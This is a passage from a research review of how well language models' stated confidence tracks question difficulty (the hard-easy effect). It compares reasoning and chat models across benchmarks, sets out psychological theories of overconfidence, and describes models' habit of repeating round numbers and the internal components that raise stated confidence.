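- Semantic entropy measures variation when the wording stays the same. The model answers the original problem seven times with some randomness, and the researchers group answers that mean the same thing. The entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. It is 0 if all seven agree and 0.68 if they divide four to three.
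- Solution length is the number of tokens in the response.
- Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over the whole response.

In one HARP example, the small model Qwen3 8B got the original problem right. On the seven rewritten versions, it answered E twice and A three times, and twice gave no usable answer. The Es form one matching pair and the As form three, so 17 of the 21 pairs don't match, which gives an instability of 0.81. Three quarters of the models had failed on this problem, and the instability reflected its difficulty even though Qwen3 8B's original answer was right.

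The table gives the average rank correlation of each measure with difficulty, first for all problems and then for those the tested model answered correctly.

| Measure | HARP, all | E2H-AMC, all | HARP, correct only | E2H-AMC, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer instability | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.423 | 0.550 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.509 | 0.508 | 0.398 | 0.476 |
| Solution length | 0.573 | 0.489 | 0.481 | 0.588 |
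| Token entropy | 0.236 | 0.262 | 0.150 | 0.133 |

Models fail more often on hard problems, so any measure that separates right answers from wrong ones will correlate somewhat with difficulty. The last two columns rule this out by treating correct and wrong answers separately. Among correct answers, the first three measures were still clearly related to difficulty. Among wrong answers, all four correlations were weak, between 0.14 and 0.21.

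Harder questions also tended to get less stable answers in reading comprehension, formal deduction and the general-knowledge test MMLU. The correlations between difficulty and instability ranged from 0.24 to 0.48, but these experiments used only three models. Part of the relationship could come from unusable replies, which count as disagreements. If a model fails to finish its answer more often on hard problems, instability rises even if its finished answers agree.

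Solution length is also an inconsistent sign of difficulty. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) compared the response lengths of two models. Among questions that were easy for them, both models wrote more on those that were harder for the other model. But among questions that were hard for them, they did not consistently write more on those that were also hard for the other. Length may therefore stop growing once a question is well beyond the model's ability.

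Stated probabilities tracked difficulty less closely than answer instability did. When Bao and colleagues asked models to rate difficulty from 1 to 5 instead of stating a probability, the correlations with difficulty rose from 0.39 to 0.47 on HARP and from 0.29 to 0.39 on E2H-AMC. Instability had an advantage over stated probability because it was measured over seven attempts, while the model gave its probability without solving the problem. Even so, models' behavior contains information about difficulty that is mostly missing from their stated confidence.

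Stated confidence may partly reflect how hard a question is in general, rather than the model's knowledge of its own weak points. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that a model's estimate of difficulty predicts another model's performance about as well as it predicts the model's own. Such a model could recognize a question that is hard for most models but miss one that is hard only for itself.

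Bao and colleagues' correlations compare only rankings, so they don't measure overconfidence. A model with a perfect correlation could still have a hard-easy slope close to 1.

### The test that is still missing

No published study seems to plot a language model's overconfidence against human error rates or item-response difficulty, though much of the necessary data exists. For example, *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* compares the success rates of people and models on 828 questions from Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Researchers could ask models for their confidence on the same questions.

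Other models' error rates would probably be the better measure of difficulty, and another result from Bao and colleagues suggests they work for a model outside the reference group. They sorted 200 E2H-AMC problems into four bands of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was not one of the eight reference models, got 33% right in the hardest band and 69%, 92% and 94% in the successively easier ones. Two of the reference models, Gemma 3 12B and Phi-4, averaged exactly 0% in the hardest band and 100% in the easiest, presumably because their own answers had helped define the bands. Only GPT-5.4's results are therefore suitable for measuring the effect.

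A full test would first sort questions into difficulty groups by the error rates of models from several companies. The tested model would then answer the same questions and state its confidence, always in the same format. These answers would be used only to measure its accuracy and overconfidence.

Regressing overconfidence on the other models' error rates would give a misleading slope, because a 10-point rise in their errors may lower the tested model's accuracy by only 5 points. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's sensitivity ratio avoids this by using the change in the tested model's own accuracy between the groups. The comparison reports only accuracy, which rose by about 60 points for GPT-5.4 from the hardest band to the easiest. If, hypothetically, its stated confidence had risen from 80% to 95%, the slope would be 1 − 15/60, or 0.75.

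The hardest band had only 33 problems, so the standard error of GPT-5.4's accuracy there is about 8 points. With 400 problems, it would be between 2 and 3 points.

Mistakes that all the models share would still need a separate check. Researchers could group the questions by topic, measure the other models' error rates on half of each topic's questions, and score the tested model on the other half. A single misleading question or wrong official answer then couldn't both make a topic look hard and make the tested model look overconfident. Splitting doesn't help if a whole topic consists of tricky questions, so the questions should also be a random sample from a defined subject, rather than chosen because models fail them.

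## Do reasoning models still show the effect?

Reasoning models still show the hard-easy effect, though on LifeEval it is much weaker than in chat models. They remain heavily overconfident on questions they often get wrong. The difference between reasoning and chat models is smaller than on LifeEval when both are built on the same base model, and it then depends on how researchers ask for confidence.

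### The gap on LifeEval

On LifeEval's life-expectancy questions, Michael and colleagues found a mean hard-easy slope of 0.168 for their five reasoning models and 0.732 for their six chat models. When the chance of a correct guess fell by 10 points, the reasoning models lowered their confidence by roughly 8 points on average and the chat models by less than 3.

Slopes ranged from 0.053 (DeepSeek-R1) to 0.327 (Claude Sonnet 4) for the reasoning models, and from 0.192 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 0.996 (Claude Haiku 3) for the chat models. The two groups overlap only because of Gemini 2.5 Flash; the next-lowest chat model, GPT-4o, had a slope of 0.604.

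The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability of being right averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. A high correlation doesn't guarantee a small hard-easy slope. If a model always stated 70% plus a tenth of the true probability, the correlation would be 1, but the slope would be 0.9. The reasoning models did well on both measures, so their confidence rose with the true probability and by nearly the right amount.

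A smaller slope could mean that reasoning models track difficulty better, or that they answer so many questions correctly that few hard ones remain. The second explanation doesn't work for LifeEval, where the questions were about equally hard for both groups. The reasoning models scored 54.2% on average and the chat models 52.8%, but the reasoning models' mean confidence was 53.5% and the chat models' was 66.5%.

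### Logic puzzles that only some models can solve

Higher accuracy matters much more on the ordinary tests. The table gives the five reasoning models' accuracy and mean stated confidence, in percent, on the same four tests used in the earlier table of chat models.

| Model | BoolQ | SciQ | SAT-EN | LSAT-AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83 / 96 | 97 / 92 | 98 / 84 | 42 / 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84 / 92 | 97 / 92 | 99 / 83 | 45 / 71 |
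| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 / 96 | 98 / 93 | 94 / 87 | 95 / 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 / 99 | 98 / 95 | 99 / 93 | 97 / 98 |
| GPT-o3 | 86 / 83 | 98 / 83 | 98 / 76 | 97 / 82 |

The LSAT logic puzzles were hard for the two Claude models and easy for the other three. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 41.9% right with a mean confidence of 80.9%, so it was 39 points overconfident. DeepSeek-R1 got 95.3% right with a mean confidence of 99.7%, so it was 4 points overconfident. Even 100% confidence would have made it only 5 points overconfident, so its small gap doesn't show that it would have lowered its confidence on puzzles it couldn't solve.

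GPT-o3 got 96.5% of the same puzzles right with a mean confidence of 81.5%, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 3.7's. It was underconfident by 15 points on the puzzles, 15 on SciQ, 22 on SAT-EN and 3 on BoolQ. Its mean confidence was about 82.6% on both BoolQ and SciQ, although its accuracy was 12 points higher on SciQ, so its slope between those two tests is about 1. The tests elicit confidence in different ways, which could account for part of this. Even so, a very accurate model can show the effect's underconfidence on easy questions when no test is hard enough to produce overconfidence.

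The two Claude models did poorly on one test, so their results can be compared with those on LifeEval. The slope between SAT-EN and LSAT-AR, which use nearly the same prompt, was 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 0.18 and 0.33 on LifeEval. A model can thus respond well to difficulty when a number in the question determines it, as the radius does in LifeEval, but poorly when it has to detect its own failure to solve a puzzle.

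### What separates the two groups

Michael and colleagues grouped the models by whether companies marketed them as reasoning models, which doesn't reliably show which models reasoned at length in the experiment.

The study counts Gemini 2.5 Flash as a chat model, but Google built it with an adjustable thinking budget, a limit on how many tokens it can use to reason before it replies. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) list it as a reasoning model in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. It solved 96.5% of the logic puzzles, the same as GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the other five chat models solved 29% to 38%. It very probably reasoned at length before replying.

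The two Claude models may have been tested without a long chain of thought, which Anthropic calls extended thinking and offers as an optional setting. Michael and colleagues don't say whether they turned it on. The Claude models' accuracy on the puzzles, 42% and 45%, was much closer to that of the weaker chat models than to that of the other reasoning models, which suggests that it was off.

This difference mattered more because the multiple-choice prompts limited the reasoning in the reply to 100 words, which is very little space for a scheduling puzzle with several constraints. A model that first wrote a separate chain of thought could work through the puzzle there and then summarize it in 100 words. The comparison on the logic puzzles is therefore largely between models with and without a separate chain of thought. The LifeEval prompt asked for "concise" reasoning but set no word limit.

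Moving Gemini 2.5 Flash to the reasoning group and the Claude models to the other group doesn't remove the gap on LifeEval. The mean slope is then 0.13 for the four models that probably reasoned at length and 0.67 for the other seven. But if extended thinking was off for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, they had small slopes without long reasoning, so something else must have kept their slopes small.

The models' age is one possible explanation for the difference in slopes. All six models with slopes below 0.35 came out in 2025, and all five with slopes above 0.6 came out in 2024, so any other improvement companies made between those years could have produced the same split. The closest comparison to a controlled one is between DeepSeek-V3, with a slope of 0.782, and DeepSeek-R1, with a slope of 0.053, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model. However, R1's apparent knowledge of the life tables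 could explain part of that difference.

### Reasoning and chat models built on the same base

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models with chat models from the same family, all with about 32 billion parameters. Three families had separate reasoning and chat models. The fourth, Qwen3, was a single model that could run with its long chain of thought on or off.

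Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets and rated its confidence in each answer by choosing one of ten classes, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Yoon and colleagues report that reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. The count is somewhat uncertain because two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, have identical results to three decimal places on every set, which is probably a copying error.

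Yoon and colleagues did not calculate a hard-easy slope, but two of their question sets allow an estimate. TriviaQA and NonambigQA both contain short factual questions without answer options, and all the models did worse on NonambigQA. The table's middle columns give accuracy in percent and ECE in percentage points from the experiment with the ten classes. The last two columns give the slope between the two sets, one from that experiment and one from a second in which the models stated a plain number such as 0.95. Both slopes are calculated as if all the calibration error were overconfidence.

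| Model | TriviaQA | NonambigQA | Slope, ten classes | Slope, plain number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (chat) | 71.8 / 12.9 | 51.7 / 29.7 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 72.7 / 4.2 | 49.1 / 19.5 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| GLM-4 (chat) | 81.4 / 8.4 | 64.0 / 24.6 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82.4 / 2.9 | 57.0 / 20.9 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| EXAONE-3.5 (chat) | 71.5 / 13.0 | 51.1 / 30.2 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
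| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 68.7 / 10.4 | 45.2 / 28.8 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | 71.1 / 20.7 | 51.1 / 40.3 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3, reasoning on | 76.8 / 6.3 | 53.5 / 22.6 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

With the ten classes, every reasoning model had a smaller slope than its chat counterpart. The slopes averaged 0.71 for the reasoning models and 0.90 for the chat models, a much smaller difference than on LifeEval. If some of the small errors on TriviaQA were underconfidence, the true slopes were steeper, so the reasoning models' advantage could be even smaller.

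With plain numbers, the advantage disappeared. The average slope was 0.84 for the reasoning models and 0.82 for the chat models. The reasoning models were also about as overconfident on NonambigQA, the harder set, with an average ECE of 35 points compared with 33 for the chat models. Reasoning still helped the models tell their right answers from their wrong ones. On NonambigQA, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was 73% to 80% for the reasoning models and 65% to 70% for the chat models.

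Higher accuracy can't explain the reasoning models' advantage with the ten classes. On NonambigQA, three of the four reasoning models in the table had lower ECE than their chat counterparts even though they were less accurate. On the non-mathematics questions in SuperGPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test, the chat model GLM-4 and the reasoning model GLM-Z1 both got 40.2% right, but GLM-4 had an ECE of 46.0 points and GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 32.7, which is still large.

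Yoon and colleagues also tested which parts of the chain of thought mattered. They had GPT-4.1 remove the passages where R1-Distill-Qwen considered alternatives or went back on an earlier step, leaving only a direct argument for the answer. R1-Distill-Qwen then stated its confidence again. Its accuracy barely changed, but its ECE rose from 4.2 to 16.1 points on TriviaQA and from 19.5 to 34.1 on NonambigQA. Its slope, calculated as in the table, rose from 0.65 to 0.78. With no chain of thought, the slope was 0.87.

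In contrast, removing the part where the model explicitly assessed its confidence changed the ECE by only about 2 points on TriviaQA and 1 on NonambigQA. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from exploring the question. Unlike a one-sided argument, a chain of thought that contains a rejected alternative gives the model some evidence that the question is difficult.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

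Yoon and colleagues found that forcing models to reason for longer, by adding "Wait" at the end of their chains of thought, did not reliably improve their calibration.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at low, medium and high reasoning effort and averaged the two models' results. On GPQA, the expert science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from low to high effort, and ECE fell by 5.5 points. If all the error was overconfidence, the models' mean confidence rose by about 5 points, roughly half as much as their accuracy. Their calibration improved because they solved more questions, not because they became more cautious.

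On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, extra reasoning raised accuracy only slightly and ECE considerably more. A model that doesn't know an obscure fact can rarely work it out. The larger rise in ECE is consistent with longer reasoning making a model more confident whether or not it helps.

Mei and colleagues then looked only at the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. From low to high effort, ECE on these questions rose by about 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude Sonnet 3.7. They conclude that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident.

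The way they selected these questions limits that conclusion. Because every answer in the set is wrong, accuracy is zero in every confidence bin, so the ECE equals the model's mean confidence. As with the GRACE trivia questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on its wrong answers.

A model's overall calibration can also improve while its confidence on these questions rises. Suppose a model gets 50% of all questions right at low effort, with 70% confidence in each answer, and 60% right at high effort, with 77% confidence in each. Its overconfidence falls from 20 points to 17, but its confidence on the questions it always gets wrong rises by 7 points.

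In the comparison, o3-mini became more confident in wrong answers when it reasoned for longer. The questions were the same at every level of effort, so a change in difficulty can't explain the rise. Ideally, extra reasoning would have exposed some of the mistakes and lowered confidence in them. The comparison includes only wrong answers, so it can't show whether longer reasoning changed the hard-easy slope.

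Across their five benchmarks, Mei and colleagues also found that a model's ECE was higher where its accuracy was lower. The correlation was −1 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, close to that for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and weaker for Claude Sonnet 3.7, at −0.69. Each correlation is based on five data points. The correlations show that calibration was worse on harder tests, but they don't measure how much confidence fell for each point of accuracy lost.

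Lacombe and colleagues report a much larger effect of longer reasoning, but on a different measure, which was how well a model could guess experts' ratings. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists label many findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence, and asked it to guess the missing label. In another test, it had to guess how the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) had classified the evidence that various substances cause cancer.

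The researchers varied the thinking budget from 0 to 24,576 tokens. They turned the labels into numbers and counted the model as overconfident when its average guess was higher than the experts' average label. On the IPCC statements, overconfidence rose from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% with 384 tokens. On the IARC substances, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

These figures measure the model's rating of the scientific evidence, not its confidence in its own answers. A model that guesses "very high confidence" when the experts said "medium" has overrated the evidence, but it may have low confidence in that guess. The result is therefore not direct evidence about the hard-easy effect. Lacombe and colleagues also found that models overestimated the low and medium labels in particular. Part of this is unavoidable, because a wrong guess about the lowest label can only be too high.

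The model's accuracy did not improve steadily with longer reasoning either. On 300 IPCC statements, it rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the initial gain could easily be chance.

OpenAI's GPT-5 seems to benefit from extra reasoning, up to a point. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 200 multiple-choice questions at three levels of reasoning effort. The Brier score used to grade it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. Because the Brier score depends on both accuracy and calibration, these results can't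 show whether accuracy, calibration or both improved.

### Models released in 2026

No published study seems to report the hard-easy slope, or overconfidence at graded levels of difficulty, for a model released in 2026. But several 2026 papers report how well recent models are calibrated, and the results differ greatly between models.

*ConfidenceBench* compares four types of question instead of levels of difficulty. They cover spatial reasoning, calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts a model cannot know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was underconfident on all four types. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and book questions.

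On the unknowable questions, the strongest models usually stated 25%, the chance of guessing one of four options correctly. They were right more often than that, so they were underconfident, which is the opposite of the overconfidence on hard questions seen in the hard-easy effect. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident. Models can evidently lower their confidence when it is obvious from the question that they lack the information. Misleading questions that look answerable are a harder test, and Flash-Lite's other results suggest that some recent models still fail it.

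*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) is an audit of how models answer questions from evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, hardly varied its confidence. In the "clean" condition, it gave 123 answers with confidence of 90% or more, with an average confidence of 98.5% and an accuracy of 82.9%. In the "buried" condition, it gave 118 such answers, with an average confidence of 98.4% and an accuracy of 81.4%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident in the buried one. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy differed too little between conditions to give a useful slope, but its overconfidence of about 16 points shows that strong recent models can still be poorly calibrated.

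More accurate reasoning models aren't always better calibrated. On one task in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model but had an expected calibration error of 0.27, more than twice that of GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 was much better calibrated than Gemini 3, although its accuracy was only 41%.

A reasoning model can still be very overconfident on harder tests when its training rewarded good calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one such model was overconfident by 23 points on the MinervaMath mathematics problems, 29 points on a set of reasoning problems, and 52 points on the NQ-Open factual questions.

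## Why does confidence respond too little to difficulty?

Confidence may respond too little to difficulty because it contains random error, because the model can't tell how hard the question is, or because the model tends to state the same few numbers whatever the question. On LifeEval, where the difficulty is visible in the question, the last explanation best fits the results of the chat models with the steepest hard-easy slopes, and the other two explain little of those results.

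### Two meanings of "regression"

Researchers often attribute the hard-easy effect to regression toward the mean, but they use the phrase in two ways. Sometimes they mean the sorting artifact, in which luck in the accuracy figures makes a calibrated model look miscalibrated. At other times they mean that confidence responds too little to difficulty, falling by less than 10 points when the true chance of being right falls by 10 points. Scoring a fresh batch of answers removes the artifact but doesn't change how much confidence responds to difficulty.

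Michael and colleagues call regression to the mean the "most parsimonious explanation" for the effect in people and describe it as an artifact. In their LifeEval results, however, accuracy comes from life tables, so luck doesn't affect it. The models' confidence really did respond too little to difficulty, and that needs an explanation.

Merkle found that almost any judge shows the hard-easy effect, so a theory gains no support from predicting it. The theories have to be compared on their other predictions.

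### Random error in accurate judgments

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, began with two lines of research that seemed to contradict each other. When psychologists grouped judgments by the true probability of an event, people's estimates were usually not extreme enough, which looked like underconfidence. When they grouped judgments by stated confidence and counted how often people were right, they usually found overconfidence. Erev and colleagues reanalyzed three studies and got both results from the same data. They then reproduced both with a model in which people's underlying judgments are accurate but the numbers they report contain random error.

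Suppose a weather forecaster knows the exact chance of rain each day, but an error multiplies the odds by 4 half the time and divides them by 4 the other half. A true chance of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, which become either 36 to 1 or 2.25 to 1.

| True chance | Stated half the time | Stated the other half | Mean stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.3% | 69.2% | 83.3% |
| 50% | 80.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
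| 10% | 30.8% | 2.7% | 16.7% |

On days with a 90% chance of rain, the forecaster says 83% on average, so the forecaster is underconfident on those days. If the three kinds of day are equally common, half of the days with a forecast of 80% or more have a true chance of 90%, and the other half have a true chance of 50%. The average forecast on these days is about 89%, but it rains on only 70% of them, so the forecaster is overconfident.

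The same error produces a hard-easy effect when someone chooses between two answers, A and B. On a question where each is equally likely to be right, the error makes the person think A has either an 80% or a 20% chance. They choose A in the first case and B in the second, so they are always 80% confident and right half the time. On a question where A has a 90% chance, they always choose A, with an average confidence of 83.3%. They are 30 points overconfident on the hard question and about 7 points underconfident on the easy one, which gives a slope of 0.92. They are overconfident on the hard question because they choose whichever answer the error favors.

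Random error can't explain all underconfidence, though. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) describes a 1993 experiment by Björkman, Juslin and Winman in which people judged which of two weights was heavier and which of two rectangles was longer. People were generally underconfident, whereas this kind of random error would have made them overconfident on the harder comparisons. But the evidence is mixed, because other researchers found the ordinary hard-easy effect in judgments of this type.

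Random error in stated confidence would have to be very large to explain the gap between Claude Haiku 3's confidence and its accuracy. The model got 88% of the SAT reading questions right, with a mean confidence of 67.5%. Suppose it recognized that its chance of being right was 88% on every question, but random error raised its stated confidence on half the questions and lowered it by the same amount on the other half, with a cap at 100%. To produce that mean, the error would have to be 53 points, so that Haiku 3 stated 100% on half the questions and 35% on the other half. Juslin and colleagues estimated an error of about 14 points in people.

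### Cutoffs that don't move

A rival theory is that the effect comes from how people turn a feeling of certainty into a number. Ferrell and McGoey proposed it in 1980, and Suantak, Bolger and Ferrell defended it in 1996. In this theory, a person has a set of cutoffs along a scale of certainty. A feeling above the highest cutoff becomes "100%", a slightly weaker one becomes "90%", and so on. The effect appears when the test becomes harder or easier and the person doesn't move the cutoffs far enough.

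To see why cutoffs should move, suppose each question gives the person a feeling x about which of two answers is right. It has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is +d when A is right and −d when B is right. The value of d is larger on easier tests. The person chooses A if x is positive and B if it is negative, and the chance that the choice is right is

1 / (1 + e^(−2d|x|))

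A feeling of strength |x| = 1 justifies 88% confidence on an easy test (d = 1) but only 73% on a hard one (d = 0.5).

Suppose the person has many fine cutoffs that are exactly right for a test of medium difficulty (d = 0.75) and uses them on every test. On the hard test, they get 69% right with a mean confidence of 75%. On the easy test, they get 84% right with a mean confidence of 80%. The slope is about 0.7. Confidence still falls on the hard test, because strong feelings are rarer there, but not enough to match the fall in accuracy.

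Critics object that this explanation mostly restates the effect in signal detection terms, since it doesn't explain why people leave their cutoffs in place. They may do so because they don't know how hard the test is. If hard and easy questions were mixed together and people could tell them apart only by the strength of the feeling, no strategy would beat a single set of cutoffs.

### Sensible caution

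A person or model with imperfect information about difficulty should not take that information at face value. Suppose the average success rate is m, and some sign of difficulty suggests that the success rate on this question is s. The sign might be how familiar the topic seems. It is right on average but noisy, so the best estimate lies between m and s:

estimate = m + k(s − m)

If true success rates have variance V across questions and the sign's error has variance N, the best value of k in a formula of this form is V / (V + N). When the sign has no error, k is 1 and the estimate equals s. As N grows, k falls toward 0 and the estimate moves toward m.

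With m = 0.7 and k = 0.5, questions with a true success rate of 90% get an average estimate of 0.7 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7), or 80%. Questions with a true success rate of 50% get an average estimate of 60%. The hard-easy slope is 1 − k, or 0.5.

This judge can still be perfectly calibrated. Suppose there are 100 easy questions with a success rate of 90% and 100 hard ones with a success rate of 50%. The model recognizes the difficulty of half the questions in each group and has no information about how hard the rest are.

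| What the model can tell | Questions | Stated confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 easy | 90% | 45 of 50 |
| Nothing | 50 easy, 50 hard | 70% | 70 of 100 |
| Hard | 50 hard | 50% | 25 of 50 |

Accuracy matches confidence in every row. But the model's mean confidence is 80% on the 100 easy questions, where its accuracy is 90%, and 60% on the 100 hard ones, where its accuracy is 50%. It is therefore underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident on the hard ones, by 10 points each. It couldn't remove these gaps without learning more about which questions are hard.

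Moore and Healy used this idea to explain how people estimate their scores on a quiz. In their theory, people start with an expectation, get an imperfect impression of how they did from taking the quiz, and settle on an estimate that usually lies between the two. Moore and Healy don't claim that people combine the information perfectly.

They tested the theory on 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student took 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics. Before each quiz, the students estimated the probability of each score from 0 to 10. They did so again after taking the quiz but before learning their score. They earned more money for more accurate estimates.

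Before the quizzes, the students expected to score 5.36 on average.

| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated score after the quiz | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 |

The effect is in the predicted direction but small. From the hard quizzes to the easy ones, the actual score rose by 8.15 points and the estimate by 7.14, so the estimate minus the score fell by only 0.12 points for each point of actual score. Most students evidently had a good idea of how they had done. The limits of the scale could also explain part of the gap on the hard quizzes, because a student who scored 0 can err only by guessing too high.

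Other results provide better support for the theory. Students who were less sure of their estimates were further off, underestimating more on the easy quizzes and overestimating more on the hard ones (correlations of .45 and .47). Students also relied more on their prior expectations when estimating the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant, about whom they had less information, than when estimating their own (weights of .28 and .08). Practice didn't steadily reduce the errors over the 18 quizzes, which makes sense if the students were already using their information reasonably well.

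The students in the experiment were also too sure of their estimates. Ranges of scores to which they gave an average probability of 90.5% contained the actual score 73.1% of the time. Moore and Healy say that their theory explains little about when people are too sure of their estimates.

### Round numbers and habitual levels in language models

A simpler reason confidence can respond too little to difficulty is that a language model keeps writing the same number. On LifeEval, Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the confidences stated by chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. Only 21 of the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 are multiples of 5, so a model without a bias toward round numbers would write them about a fifth of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote multiples of 5 18% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 29% of the time.

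Rounding alone doesn't cause the hard-easy effect, since rounding to the nearest 5% changes a number by at most 2.5 points. The effect arises when a model keeps writing a number like 80% as questions get harder, and a model that rounds every number can still lower its confidence from 90% to 10%. Slopes varied widely even among models that almost always rounded. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3 wrote a multiple of 5% in every answer and had slopes of 0.604 and 0.996, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 98.8% of its answers and had a slope of 0.327.

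*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) examined this habit in six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered 1,000 MMLU questions, the 1,319 GSM8K math problems, and 817 TruthfulQA questions, which test common misconceptions. After each answer, they rated their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68% of the questions, and GPT-5.2 wrote 95 for 42%.

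Each model's most common confidence rating was the same on all three tests. GPT-5.2 chose 95 on 41% of the MMLU questions, 43% of the GSM8K problems and 42% of the TruthfulQA questions. According to Dai and Wang, its accuracy on these answers was 89%, 85% and 81%, so a rating of 95 meant a different chance of being right on each test.

These accuracy figures are hard to trust. For all six models, accuracy at the most common number falls by exactly 4 points from MMLU to GSM8K and by another 4 to TruthfulQA. Each figure rests on a few hundred answers, so sampling error alone should have made the drops differ. GPT-5.2's overall accuracy of 78% on GSM8K is also implausibly low, since Ma and colleagues measured 93.8% for the far smaller Qwen3 4B Instruct. The clustering on round numbers is more credible because it agrees with the LifeEval results.

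Dai and Wang also changed the scale. When they asked for a number from 0 to 73, GPT-5.2 still gave a multiple of 5 in 77% of its answers. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, models stayed near the top instead of spreading their ratings over the new range. The middle 90% of Qwen3 30B's ratings spanned just over one point, or 3.1% of the range. If these results hold up, the models were partly repeating familiar numbers rather than rating their confidence on the scale they were given.

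### Components that raise stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that produce high stated confidence. They studied two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, on MMLU and two sets of factual questions, PopQA and NQ-Open. Each model answered a question and then, in a second step, rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

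The researchers replaced each wrong answer with the correct one and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. They then measured how strongly the model favored high numbers over low ones, using logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. They took the average logit for a set of numbers from 70 to 99 and subtracted the average for a set from 0 to 30.

In many cases, inserting the correct answer made the model less confident. Zhao and colleagues selected these cases and traced the drop in confidence through the model's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and its MLP blocks, which process the information at each position. The most important components were mostly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across all three sets of questions.

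A control experiment with Qwen2.5 3B tested whether the drop in confidence depended on the inserted answer being correct. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had wrongly answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with the correct answer, another wording of it, a plausible wrong answer or an absurd one.

| Inserted answer | Example | Average change in the measure |
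|---|---|---|
| Correct | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct, different wording | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible but wrong | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated | board game | −8.68 |

The preference for high numbers fell by about the same amount each time. In these cases, the components raised confidence in the model's own answer, and whether the inserted answer was correct made little difference. The researchers had selected cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence, so the first row was bound to be negative and only the other three are informative.

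The components also had a causal effect on the models' confidence ratings. Removing the 3,000 most important of the 527,743 connections between the analyzed components in Qwen2.5 3B eliminated 79% of its preference for high numbers on PopQA and at least 74% in the other three tests. Zhao and colleagues also partly canceled the confidence signal in ten components while the model was rating its confidence. On PopQA, the best setting lowered ECE from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen2.5 3B and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama 3.2 3B. The improvements on MMLU were smaller, from 0.28 to 0.19 in Qwen and from 0.17 to 0.07 in Llama.

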